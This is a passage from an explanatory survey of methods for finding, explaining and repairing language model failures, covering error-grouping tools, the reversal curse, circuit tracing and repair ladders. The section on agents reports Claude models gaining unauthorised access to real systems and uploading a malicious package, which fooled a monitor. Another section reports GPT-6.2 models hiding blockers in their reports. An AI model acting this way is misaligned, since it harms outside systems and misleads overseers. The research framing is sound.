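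An average score doesn't show what went wrong, so a grader looking for failure modes also has to note why each piece of work fell short. A note such as "relied on its first attempt" is more useful than a list of failed tasks because it could also apply to tasks that no model has tried yet. But a handful of tasks can only suggest such a pattern. To test it, the grader could write new tasks in which the obvious first approach visibly fails, and count how often each model tries another.

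### Grouping results that already exist

Reading errors by hand doesn't scale to benchmarks with thousands of items, so researchers have built tools that automate part of the work. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model's result on every item in a benchmark to list the skills at which the model is weak.

EvalTree uses a language model to describe the skill that each item requires. It then groups similar descriptions and keeps dividing the groups until it reaches single items, producing a tree of skills from broad to narrow. On MATH, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that use trigonometry.

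To find weaknesses, the program starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy on each skill is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a skill only if accuracy on all of its large enough sub-skills is also significantly below the threshold. If a model is good at basic operations but bad at abstract algebra, the program therefore reports "abstract algebra" rather than the broader "algebra".

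Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with TextDiff, which has a language model describe how a sample of passed items differs from a sample of failed ones, and QualEval, which sorts items into a flat list of skills. They used each method to identify weak skills in one part of a benchmark, then measured accuracy on those skills in another part. Accuracy was lowest on the skills that EvalTree identified. Checking the weaknesses on separate items is important here because EvalTree runs many significance tests without correcting for their number.

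The researchers also simulated results for a hypothetical model with ten planted weaknesses. For most list lengths, EvalTree recovered these weaknesses better than the other methods did at their best. But the planted weaknesses were all of the kind EvalTree is designed to find, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would detect that a model fails on long questions or tends to answer with round numbers.

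*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) starts from a table showing which of 18 models passed each of 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. If the same models fail two tasks, the tasks may require the same missing ability even when they look nothing alike. FailureScope therefore groups tasks mostly by which models fail them and gives little weight to their text. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and the method sorted them into 25 groups, most of which included tasks from different benchmarks.

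The main practical use is to find a new model's weaknesses with few tasks. Saban left out each model in turn, rebuilt the groups without it, and tried to rank its weaknesses from a small sample. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| Way of choosing tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across FailureScope's groups | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
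| Spread across benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain tasks | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The advantage at 50 tasks is large, but it disappears at 100. The comparison also favours FailureScope, because the goal is to recover a ranking of FailureScope's own groups.

The groups are only loosely separated. Their silhouette, a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, is 0.12. Shuffling each model's results gave a negative value, so the groups are not a product of chance. Saban filled the 55% of table entries that were missing with each model's average. When Saban tried to predict which groups a new model would fail, the best method simply copied the record of the most similar known model.

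### Searching for new errors

A benchmark can reveal only the weaknesses that its items happen to test. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, use benchmark items as starting points and have a language model write new questions, with web search and Python to help it get the answers right. The tool either moves to a new topic or writes variations on an earlier question. It chooses which question to develop next by the score

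failure rate + β√(ln N / n)

The failure rate is the share of questions derived from this one that the model got wrong. N is the number of times the search has visited the question's parent in the tree, and n is the number of times it has visited the question itself. The second term is large for questions the search has rarely visited, and β sets the weight of that term. The search therefore returns to areas where the model keeps failing but also explores others.

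Between 71% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the starting benchmark. The rate was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier tool, and 35% to 46% for PAIR, which was built to get around models' safety training rather than to map their weaknesses.

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search Wikipedia in a similar way. When a model fails questions about one paragraph, their program looks for similar paragraphs. It also rephrases each question several times, so that failing one wording doesn't count as a gap in knowledge. Across eight models, the average error rate was 38% on the program's questions and 30% on questions from a rival tool, AutoBencher.

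However, a high error rate is a poor measure of a tool's success, because the tool could reach 100% by finding one question the model always fails and rewording it a hundred times.

### Groups that only describe a topic

Software that groups questions by their text will usually group them by subject. A group of chemistry errors might then mix unrelated failures, such as misread units, forgotten facts and arithmetic slips. Huang and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a description of the error to each question before grouping. They then use a model to name each group. They also give this model some failures from the group's edge, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right, which helps it describe where the failures stop.

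Even so, one of the groups they highlight for GPT-5.2 is about hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. A chemist may take that as a reason to be careful, but can't tell from it what GPT-5.2 gets wrong.

Five human annotators saw sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another, and picked the outsider 93% of the time. This shows that the groups are coherent, but if the outsider is about a different subject, an annotator can spot it without understanding the errors. A stricter test would take all five failures from the same subject.

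Depending on the model, 32% to 50% of the failures ProbeLLM found didn't fit into any group. Many errors are one-offs, and forcing them into groups would create false patterns, so this isn't necessarily a fault. A tester who reports failure modes should still say how many errors fall outside them.

FailureScope has a different weakness, because the same models may fail a history question and a programming task for unrelated reasons. Saban classes 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures, and the method cannot separate them because their results are all the same. When applied to long conversations, the method put 162 cases that all five models failed into one group. Saban calls this "deep-context collapse" because most of the conversations were long. That may be right, but a scoring rule too strict for long conversations would produce the same group.

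### Labels that nobody checked

In FailureScope, GPT-5.4 names each group after seeing five of its tasks, although the average group has about 50. A language model can find a plausible theme in almost any five tasks. One check is to give people the name and a mix of other tasks from inside and outside the group, and see whether they can tell which ones belong.

Huang and colleagues had annotators rate how faithful the descriptions were to the evidence. The average rating of 4.3 out of 5 is encouraging, but the annotators saw only a few representative failures from each group, which are the ones a description is most likely to fit.

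Testers also use language models to decide whether an answer is a failure. This can work well on questions with a known answer: ProbeLLM's automatic judge agreed with people in every case they reviewed. It works much less well on open-ended products. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a benchmark of 240 paid projects. People found that GPT-5.5 met a professional standard in 6.3% of cases, but an AI judge's figure was almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed, and a judge would have had to open the model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the systems correctly, but testers need accurate counts to measure how common a failure is.

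Sorting the errors sometimes reveals that the model judging the results is unreliable. In a set of simulated attacks on agents, Saban found a group where a model's verdicts on whether the attacks had succeeded differed from the actual outcomes by 73 to 100 percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues had a similar surprise with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. EvalTree identified "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication" as a weakness of GPT-4, and ranked it below much less capable models like Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests in that group were toxic. GPT-4 had refused them, and voters tended to prefer models that complied, so the apparent weakness came from how people voted.

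### Searches that reward bad questions

A question with a wrong answer key makes every competent model appear to fail. A search for failures will count such a question as a discovery and generate variations on it, which may repeat the error in the answer key.

Defective questions are common before filtering. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) had one model guess at another's weaknesses and write questions to exploit them. A separate judge model rejected 40% to 70% of the questions, depending on the subject, for being incorrect, off-topic or too easy. A filter then removed another 20% to 50% for being too similar to existing questions.

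Filters also let some bad questions through. In the human audit of ProbeLLM, about 6.4% of the answer keys did not pass as correct. How much this matters depends on the model under test. If d is the share of questions with a wrong key and e is the model's error rate on sound questions, the share of apparent failures that are false is

d / (d + (1 − d) × e)

provided that every wrong key produces a failure. With d at 6.4%, a weak model that gets 80% of the sound questions wrong has about 8% false failures. For a strong model that gets 10% wrong, the figure is 41%. The same question set could therefore be good enough for diagnosing the weak model and nearly useless for the strong one.

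The best protection is to take the answers from a reliable source and have people check a sample of the apparent failures. Song and colleagues had people review 1,000 questions written from Wikipedia paragraphs, and all 1,000 questions passed.

### Patterns that vanish on new cases

In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) tested whether patterns found in old errors predict new ones. They gave Llama 3.3 70B each MATH problem five times and kept those it got wrong every time. Another model proposed hypotheses about the concepts behind these failures, and software scored each hypothesis by how well it matched the existing results. Llama then wrote new problems to fit the best hypotheses. The researchers removed flawed problems and checked the answer keys with three stronger models and by hand.

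They did this with five lists of mathematical skills, from coarse to fine, and tested two hypotheses from each list on 20 problems. Llama scored 77% on the original benchmark.

| Skill list | Best-scoring hypothesis | New problems solved | Second-best hypothesis | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier work | Calculation and conversion | 90% | Coordinate geometry with graphs | 95% |
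| Very coarse | Geometry with algebra | 70% | Prealgebra with algebra | 90% |
| Coarse | Modular arithmetic and divisibility | 45% | Spatial reasoning and theorems | 60% |
| Medium | Evaluating and composing functions | 90% | Linear systems | 95% |
| Fine | Evaluating functions, basic transformations | 55% | Integer arithmetic | 95% |

All ten hypotheses had been among the best at describing Llama's old failures, but six of them led to problems that Llama solved at least 90% of the time.

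Fu and colleagues emphasize that the better-scoring hypothesis gave the harder problems in all five pairs. This is some evidence that the scores track difficulty, although in two pairs the difference was a single problem. With only 20 problems per hypothesis, the 45% result has a 95% interval from about 26% to 66%. Of the ten results, only this one would still be significantly below 77% after a correction for ten tests.

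The benchmark score may be the wrong baseline, though. Problems that Llama writes could be easier or harder than MATH problems for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, and the six sets with scores of 90% or 95% suggest that they tend to be easier. Problems that Llama wrote without any hypothesis would be a fairer baseline. The two hypotheses about evaluating functions also sound nearly the same but led to scores of 90% and 55%, so either the transformations matter a great deal or the results depend heavily on which problems Llama wrote.

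### The test a failure mode must pass

The definition of a failure mode has to let someone who has never seen the model's answers pick out the cases where the model is expected to fail. Many MAST categories can't be used this way yet. For example, "incorrect verification" describes what happened in a run but doesn't predict which new tasks will go wrong. Adding a condition such as "when the checking agent sees only the final figure" would turn it into a prediction.

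In the date example, the tester's definition might be "leaves out 29 February when the interval includes it". The tester writes 100 new questions with such intervals and pairs each with a matching question that uses the same days and months in an ordinary year. The paired questions have the same topic, wording and length, so a general weakness with dates would affect both sets. A program calculates the correct answers. Before running the model, the tester predicts that the error rate will be at least 15 percentage points higher on the leap-day questions, and that most of the extra wrong answers will be exactly one day short.

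The difference will probably be smaller than the original 45% against 9%, since the tester noticed this pattern partly because it was so striking. Suppose the model gets 35 leap-day questions and 10 of the twins wrong, and 28 of the 35 wrong answers are one day short. The failure mode has passed the test, and the tester has a better estimate of its size. If the wrong answers were too long as often as too short, leap-day intervals would still be harder for the model, but "leaves out 29 February" would be the wrong description. If the model did equally well on both sets, the tester should drop the category, even though it fitted 18 of the original 60 errors.

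## Testing explanations of why a model fails

The leap-day test shows which date questions the model gets wrong, but not why. The model might treat 2028 as an ordinary year, or it might identify 2028 as a leap year when asked but still count only 28 days in February. Either fault would produce answers that are one day short.

Describing the failure is enough to warn people not to use the model for such questions, but fixing it or predicting where else it will appear requires an explanation. If the explanation is that the model treats 2028 as a non-leap year, for instance, the model should also answer that 2028 has 365 days.

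### Four grades of evidence

Evidence for an explanation comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- A correlation links the errors to some feature of the cases. The model may fail most often on years that are rare in its training text. But rare years also tend to lie far in the past or future, and that could be the real cause.
- A controlled change to the input alters one thing and keeps the rest. Adding "2028 is a leap year" to half of the questions should remove the errors if the model was missing that fact. The other half can get an irrelevant sentence of the same length.
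- A change to the training data means training copies of a model on texts that differ only in the suspected cause. This can show how a failure arises, but it is expensive, so researchers usually do it with small models or a short round of fine-tuning.
- A change to the internals means finding activity that seems to encode "leap year", altering it, and checking whether the answer moves by exactly one day. This comes closest to testing the mechanism itself, but a crude alteration can damage the model in ways that look like the predicted effect.

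This ranking assumes that the experiments are equally careful. A well-controlled change to a model's input is better evidence than a poorly controlled change to its internals. One study can also contain several grades of evidence. McCoy and colleagues experimentally varied how probable their cipher sentences were, but they couldn't vary how often each shift appeared in GPT-4's training text, so their finding that GPT-4 did better on common shifts is only a correlation.

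### Miscounted letters

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", often answering two instead of three. The popular explanation is tokenization. A model might receive the word as two tokens, "straw" and "berry", each encoded as a number instead of as letters.

There are at least two rival explanations. The model may have the letters but lose count of them, or it may produce a small, common number whatever the word. The three accounts predict different results:

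| Test | Tokens hide the letters | Model loses count | Model gives a habitual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell the word | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Count a letter in the whole word | Wrong for most words | Wrong when the letter occurs many times | Right only when the usual number is correct |
| Count it with a space between all letters | Right | Still wrong for high counts | The same wrong number |

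McCoy and colleagues' spelling test counts against the simple form of the first account, since GPT-4 passed it almost perfectly. Some evidence from inside a model also counts against it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through its features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept or operation. When a prompt hid a word in the initials of four other words, some features picked out the first letter of each. Dai and Fan's models lost count of repeated symbols and jumped to round numbers, although that task involves no spelling.

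A weaker version of the tokenization account is still possible, in which tokens make the letters harder to use but don't hide them. A model that spells out a word can count the letters one by one in its own output, while a model that has to answer with a single number has no written list to count from.

Putting spaces between the letters, as in "s t r a w b e r r y", usually gives each letter its own token. If accuracy rises, the separate tokens are a likely cause, but the spaces also make the word longer and stranger. A good control is "stra wber ry", which looks just as odd but keeps most of the letters in multi-letter tokens. Any errors that remain when every letter has its own token must have another cause.

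Removing the splitting completely requires training a model without it. A researcher could train two small models on the same text, one with ordinary tokens and one with single characters. If the character model is better at counting letters in words but no better at counting items in a list, tokenization caused the difference. However, the character model needs many more steps to process the same text, so the researcher can't match the two models on both text and computation.

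The evidence so far suggests that models miscount letters both because tokenization makes individual letters hard to access and because models count unreliably anyway. Models that reason before answering can spell the word out first, which removes much of the tokenization problem. "Strawberry" is now a poor test because the right answer is widely available online.

### The reversal curse

Tokenization can't be the cause when a model recalls a fact in one order but not in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Some facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others always put the description first. The data contained 30 facts of each kind, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The researchers then asked about them in both orders:

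| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In 12 training runs across four model sizes, models tested on the reversed facts never gave the correct name a detectably higher probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders, as examples of the pattern, didn't help.

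The researchers controlled the training data, so their result is strong evidence that order matters. Their test using questions about real people is less conclusive. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. Most of these parents are obscure, which makes the reversed question harder for anyone. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. To check this, the researchers tested Llama-1 models without such training and found a similar gap.

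Berglund and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't work out that "A is B" implies "B is A". They put the original sentence in the prompt, and GPT-4 reversed it easily, which ruled out this explanation. The failure therefore concerns facts a model has learned in training.

One proposed explanation is that next-word training optimizes only the immediate prediction. When a model learns to produce B after A, training may adjust its representation of A to include information about B, but that step doesn't require the model to produce A from B. If this is right, models should succeed once they are trained to predict A from B, and should otherwise fail even if they are given both sides of the sentence.

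Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this prediction with masked training, in which software hides some words and the model learns to fill them in. Ordinary next-word training gave almost no correct reversals. Masked training did much better, both in models that read in both directions and in left-to-right models that saw a masked copy of each sentence first. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding A:

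| Facts | Reads in both directions | Left to right, with a masked copy | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns are hard to compare because the researchers used two quite different models, BERT-Large and the much larger Gemma 3, for the nonsense words and celebrities. The last column is better evidence because only the choice of hidden words changed. It shows that reading in both directions isn't enough and that the model must also be trained to predict A.

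*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for the model GLM and 0% for Llama on one reversal task, and attributes the gap to their training objectives. But the models differ in other ways that could also explain the gap. The more convincing result is that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's own accuracy by about 70 points.

Changing the training data can also reduce the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) greatly improved models' performance on reversals by training them on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that, with an addition to the training data, even a one-layer left-to-right model can learn to reverse facts. Predicting text from left to right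 therefore doesn't make the curse inevitable.

It remains unclear whether a model that passes has learned one fact or two. When Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse, the two were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between that fact and certain others. The researchers think the models store two separate entries, which fits the data, but the evidence is correlational and they acknowledge that a more complicated link could exist. A stronger test would alter the forward entry and check whether the reverse changes too. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, in which editing a fact inside a model did not change its reverse.

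Another explanation is that models haven't learned how words such as "father" and "son" relate. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates this from the effect of order by including questions about family relations in which the people appear in the same order as in training. If order is the only problem, models should answer these questions correctly.

The reversed question also has to be valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always preserve the meaning. "A spaniel is a dog" doesn't imply that a dog is a spaniel, so a model that doesn't reverse it is correct.

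As of 2026, the reversal curse still appears when standard next-word training presents new facts in only one order. It is less visible in everyday use because training text states well-known facts in both orders. It matters most to someone who fine-tunes a model on facts from a source such as company records and expects it to answer questions about them in either direction.

### How a model adds two-digit numbers

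The experiments on reversals mostly changed the training. Lindsey and colleagues instead changed the activity inside a finished model. Their method, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* introduces, has three steps:

1. Train a replacement model that imitates part of the original, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original's own units.
2. For one prompt, draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced each other and the answer.
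3. Treat the graph as a hypothesis. Suppress or strengthen features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results.

For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The third account of 12-digit addition in the earlier invented example is based on this finding.

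The most persuasive test used text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the right answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the lookup feature for 6 + 9 was active. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. If the model had simply remembered the year, there would be no reason for the last digit to change to 8.

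When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same estimate and lookup features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because models learn to explain addition by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to add by a separate process.

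### Why a model invents facts about people

Models sometimes make up facts instead of declining to answer. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain this, because Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown name, but credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude that seemed to be active by default whenever someone asked it a question. Features for familiar people and known answers suppressed them, as happened with the basketball player Michael Jordan. The researchers hypothesized that a familiar name can suppress the "can't answer" features even if the model lacks the particular fact requested.

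"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests in both directions whether "known answer" features keep Claude from declining to answer. Strengthening these features when Claude was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays made it name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes produced uncertain replies. The features were weakly active when Claude was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, and suppressing them substantially led it to decline.

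Strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made Claude decline to answer about Michael Jordan, but it didn't. Many of the other effects appeared only when the researchers pushed features far beyond their normal strength. The mechanism is probably real but incomplete, and the Karpathy case is a single example. A tester without access to the weights could still check the mechanism's main prediction, that made-up answers are more common for obscure facts about famous people than for the same kinds of facts about unknown people.

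### Agents that broke into real systems

Agents are harder to diagnose because a run may contain thousands of steps. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. At first Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their environment was simulated.

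In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on the models' own statements. In a new assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and considered whether the models had mistakenly believed they were in a simulation or had tended to disregard contrary evidence. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

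Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system. It showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, but during the original run the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Part of this gap may exist because only the copies were asked.

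In the more informative experiment, researchers went back to just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, edited the earlier text to include signs that the target was real, and let the model continue many times. If the model had gone ahead because it mistakenly believed the target was not real, these signs should have made it upload less often. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

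The model stopped uploading by the original route only when it was told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. So the model's beliefs about the host had some effect, but the mere possibility of real harm did not. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own momentum contributed to the failure.

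Claude Opus 4.7 did similar damage for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company, but when researchers asked, it usually answered that it had permission. They tested that explanation by adding different information to the transcript:

| Added to the transcript | Runs with further action against the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
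| A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made no difference, but evidence about permission did. "Models attack real systems during tests" therefore reasonably describes what happened, but the attacks don't have a single explanation.

The edited transcripts can't perfectly recreate the original environment, and the model continues from text that already includes its earlier misbehaviour. Another limitation is that Anthropic investigated its own models, though it has given METR access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's search of the training process found no single root cause. A version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting boundaries showed less biased reasoning in simulations. This supports the idea that such training helps, but a successful repair may not identify the original cause.

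### What internal methods cannot yet establish

Changing a model's internals can show that a mechanism affects an answer, but not yet that researchers have found the whole mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published mostly successes. Their graphs include "error nodes" for activity that the replacement model fails to reproduce. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it couldn't explain why Claude used a hint in one of their math problems.

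A replacement model may even match the original model's output while misrepresenting how the original computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the type of replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the replacement matched the output but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Training the replacement to use few features, as is usual, can encourage this error, and there is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Researchers should therefore test an attribution graph in the original model before relying on it.

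Failing to find a mechanism proves even less. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding no dangerous computation is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

AI agents may eventually reduce the effort such work requires. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 84 small models whose mechanisms were known. The best agent identified the general role of 79% of the components, but the highest score for describing what the components actually did was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually began with sensible hypotheses. Their errors came more often from testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code failed.

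Evidence from a model's internal activity is especially hard to interpret when the question is what the model "believes". Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output described them as real. That could indicate unspoken doubt, but the tool can also produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

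### Why a model's own explanation is only a lead

Asking a model why it failed is easy and sometimes useful. On ConceptARC, the rules that models stated usually matched their answers. Researchers also found the right experiment through Opus 4.7's answer about permission. But when they asked who had granted that permission, the model conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when it was promised that the operators wouldn't read the reply. Answers that depend this much on the wording of the question can't establish what caused the behaviour.

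Written reasoning has the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate unaided, and suggested an answer. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the suggestion. To check this, they changed the suggested answer, and Claude's working changed to reach the new one. On a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

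An explanation can also mislead whoever is checking the model. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation made them look permissible. When researchers showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

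## Using a diagnosis to repair the model, and a repair to test the diagnosis

A repair tests a diagnosis only if rival diagnoses predict that the repair will fail. In the leap-day example, telling the model that 2028 is a leap year should help only if the model was missing that fact. A date calculator should remove the errors either way, so its success would not show what caused them. The calculator is still probably the better repair, because it also prevents mistakes that nobody has found yet.

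### The ladder of repairs

Repairs differ in how deeply they change the system. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, arrange them on four levels, from the cheapest to the most invasive:

| Level | What changes | Example for leap days | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model receives | "Check whether the interval includes 29 February" | May disturb other answers |
| Scaffold | The software around the model | A date calculator, or a second call that checks the first | More calls and longer waits |
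| Inference-time change | The model's internal activity while it answers | Strengthening a "leap year" feature | Requires access to the weights |
| Retraining | The weights | Fine-tuning on questions with leap days | Creates a new model that needs testing again |

Starting with a prompt, at the top of the table, makes sense because a prompt is easy to undo. If a short reminder fixes the failure, the model already had the capability and the repair elicited it.

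OpenAI used a prompt to repair Codex, its coding agent, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two tests of whether a model mentions obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

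The success of this repair suggests that the models can recognise and describe obstacles, but it doesn't explain why they leave them out by default. Training may have rewarded reports that sound successful, or the models may treat such details as unimportant. The repair also applies only in Codex, so a developer who runs the same model in another scaffold has to add similar instructions. An instruction to report obstacles could lead a model to invent some, so a test of the repair should include jobs in which nothing went wrong.

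It is also unclear how well the result carries over to real work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the repair would look more effective than it is.

### Fine-tuning as a diagnostic test

Retraining can serve as a diagnostic test as well as a repair. In the late 2010s, researchers often trained a model on one dataset and then found that it failed on a "challenge dataset" of slightly altered examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why. They fine-tuned the model on a small number of challenge examples, then tested it on unseen examples from both datasets. They distinguished three outcomes:

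- The model now does well on both. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
- Neither score changes. The failure probably reflects a weakness of the model.
- The score on the original dataset falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains an artefact, meaning an accidental pattern that gives the answers away.

Most of their experiments used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last experiment in this table used models that answer questions about a passage:

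| Challenge | Effect of fine-tuning | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| "And true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap closed | Training data |
| "And false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap closed | Training data |
| A misspelled word | Little change | Model |
| "And true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change | Model |
| Sentences about quantities | Gap closed, original score fell | Artefact |
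| A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60% of the gap closed, original score fell | Artefact |

The result on quantities shows why the original score matters. One model closed the whole gap after only 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules correctly label more than 80% of the dataset. For instance, 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct label. The model had probably learned rules like these, which gave wrong answers on ordinary sentences. Similarly, the question-answering models had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage.

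The first two outcomes are not fully conclusive. A model can learn to ignore the four words "and true is true", which would close the gap without lowering its original score. It would also have to succeed with phrases absent from the fine-tuning examples before we could call it robust to irrelevant additions. When neither score changes, the model might still have improved with more examples or a different training method. The added length had lowered one model's score by only 2.5 points before fine-tuning, so there was little to repair.

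Later studies had similar problems. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to reasoning about tables, using 100 to 300 altered examples, and improved results on the altered cases but worsened them on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the suspicion that fine-tuning fits a model to artefacts of the challenge set, and explores ways to improve the method for question answering.

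### EvalRx from diagnosis to repair

Fine-tuning on failed examples starts with the repair and infers a cause from the result. EvalRx, published in October 2026, works in the other direction. An AI agent investigates a second model's failures in five stages:

1. Probe: the agent runs the model on a set of questions with known answers and measures its behaviour on each, for instance whether rewording the question changes the answer.
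2. Explore: it tests which measurements go together with errors, correcting for the number of comparisons.
3. Diagnose: it writes one to three falsifiable hypotheses about the cause and fixes their wording before testing them.
4. Verify: it runs those tests and marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive.
5. Repair: it tries out repairs, starting at the lowest suitable level, then fixes the best one and compares it with the unchanged model on unseen cases.

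EvalRx accepts a repair only if four conditions hold:

- the diagnosis passed its test;
- the improvement on the affected cases exceeds a minimum, δ;
- the damage to other cases stays within a limit, ρ;
- the repair is no deeper on the ladder than the users have allowed.

The damage from a repair is measured against both the previous version and the original model, because a series of repairs could each cause an acceptable loss and together ruin the model. Retraining also needs a person's approval.

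Liu, Jin and colleagues describe three cases in detail: ChartQA, a set of questions about charts; the word-sorting task from BIG-Bench Hard; and MMAU, a test of audio understanding.

| | ChartQA | Word sorting | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-4-E2B | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Gemma-4-E2B |
| Repair | Scaffold that has the model transcribe the chart, then zoom in | Prompt that demands strict copying of the words | Scaffold that has the model verify an answer before committing to it |
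| Accuracy before | 49.2% | 12.0% | 43.0% |
| Accuracy after | 79.7% | 25.6% | 60.2% |
| Cases fixed | 45 | 22 | 30 |
| Cases broken | 6 | 5 | 8 |
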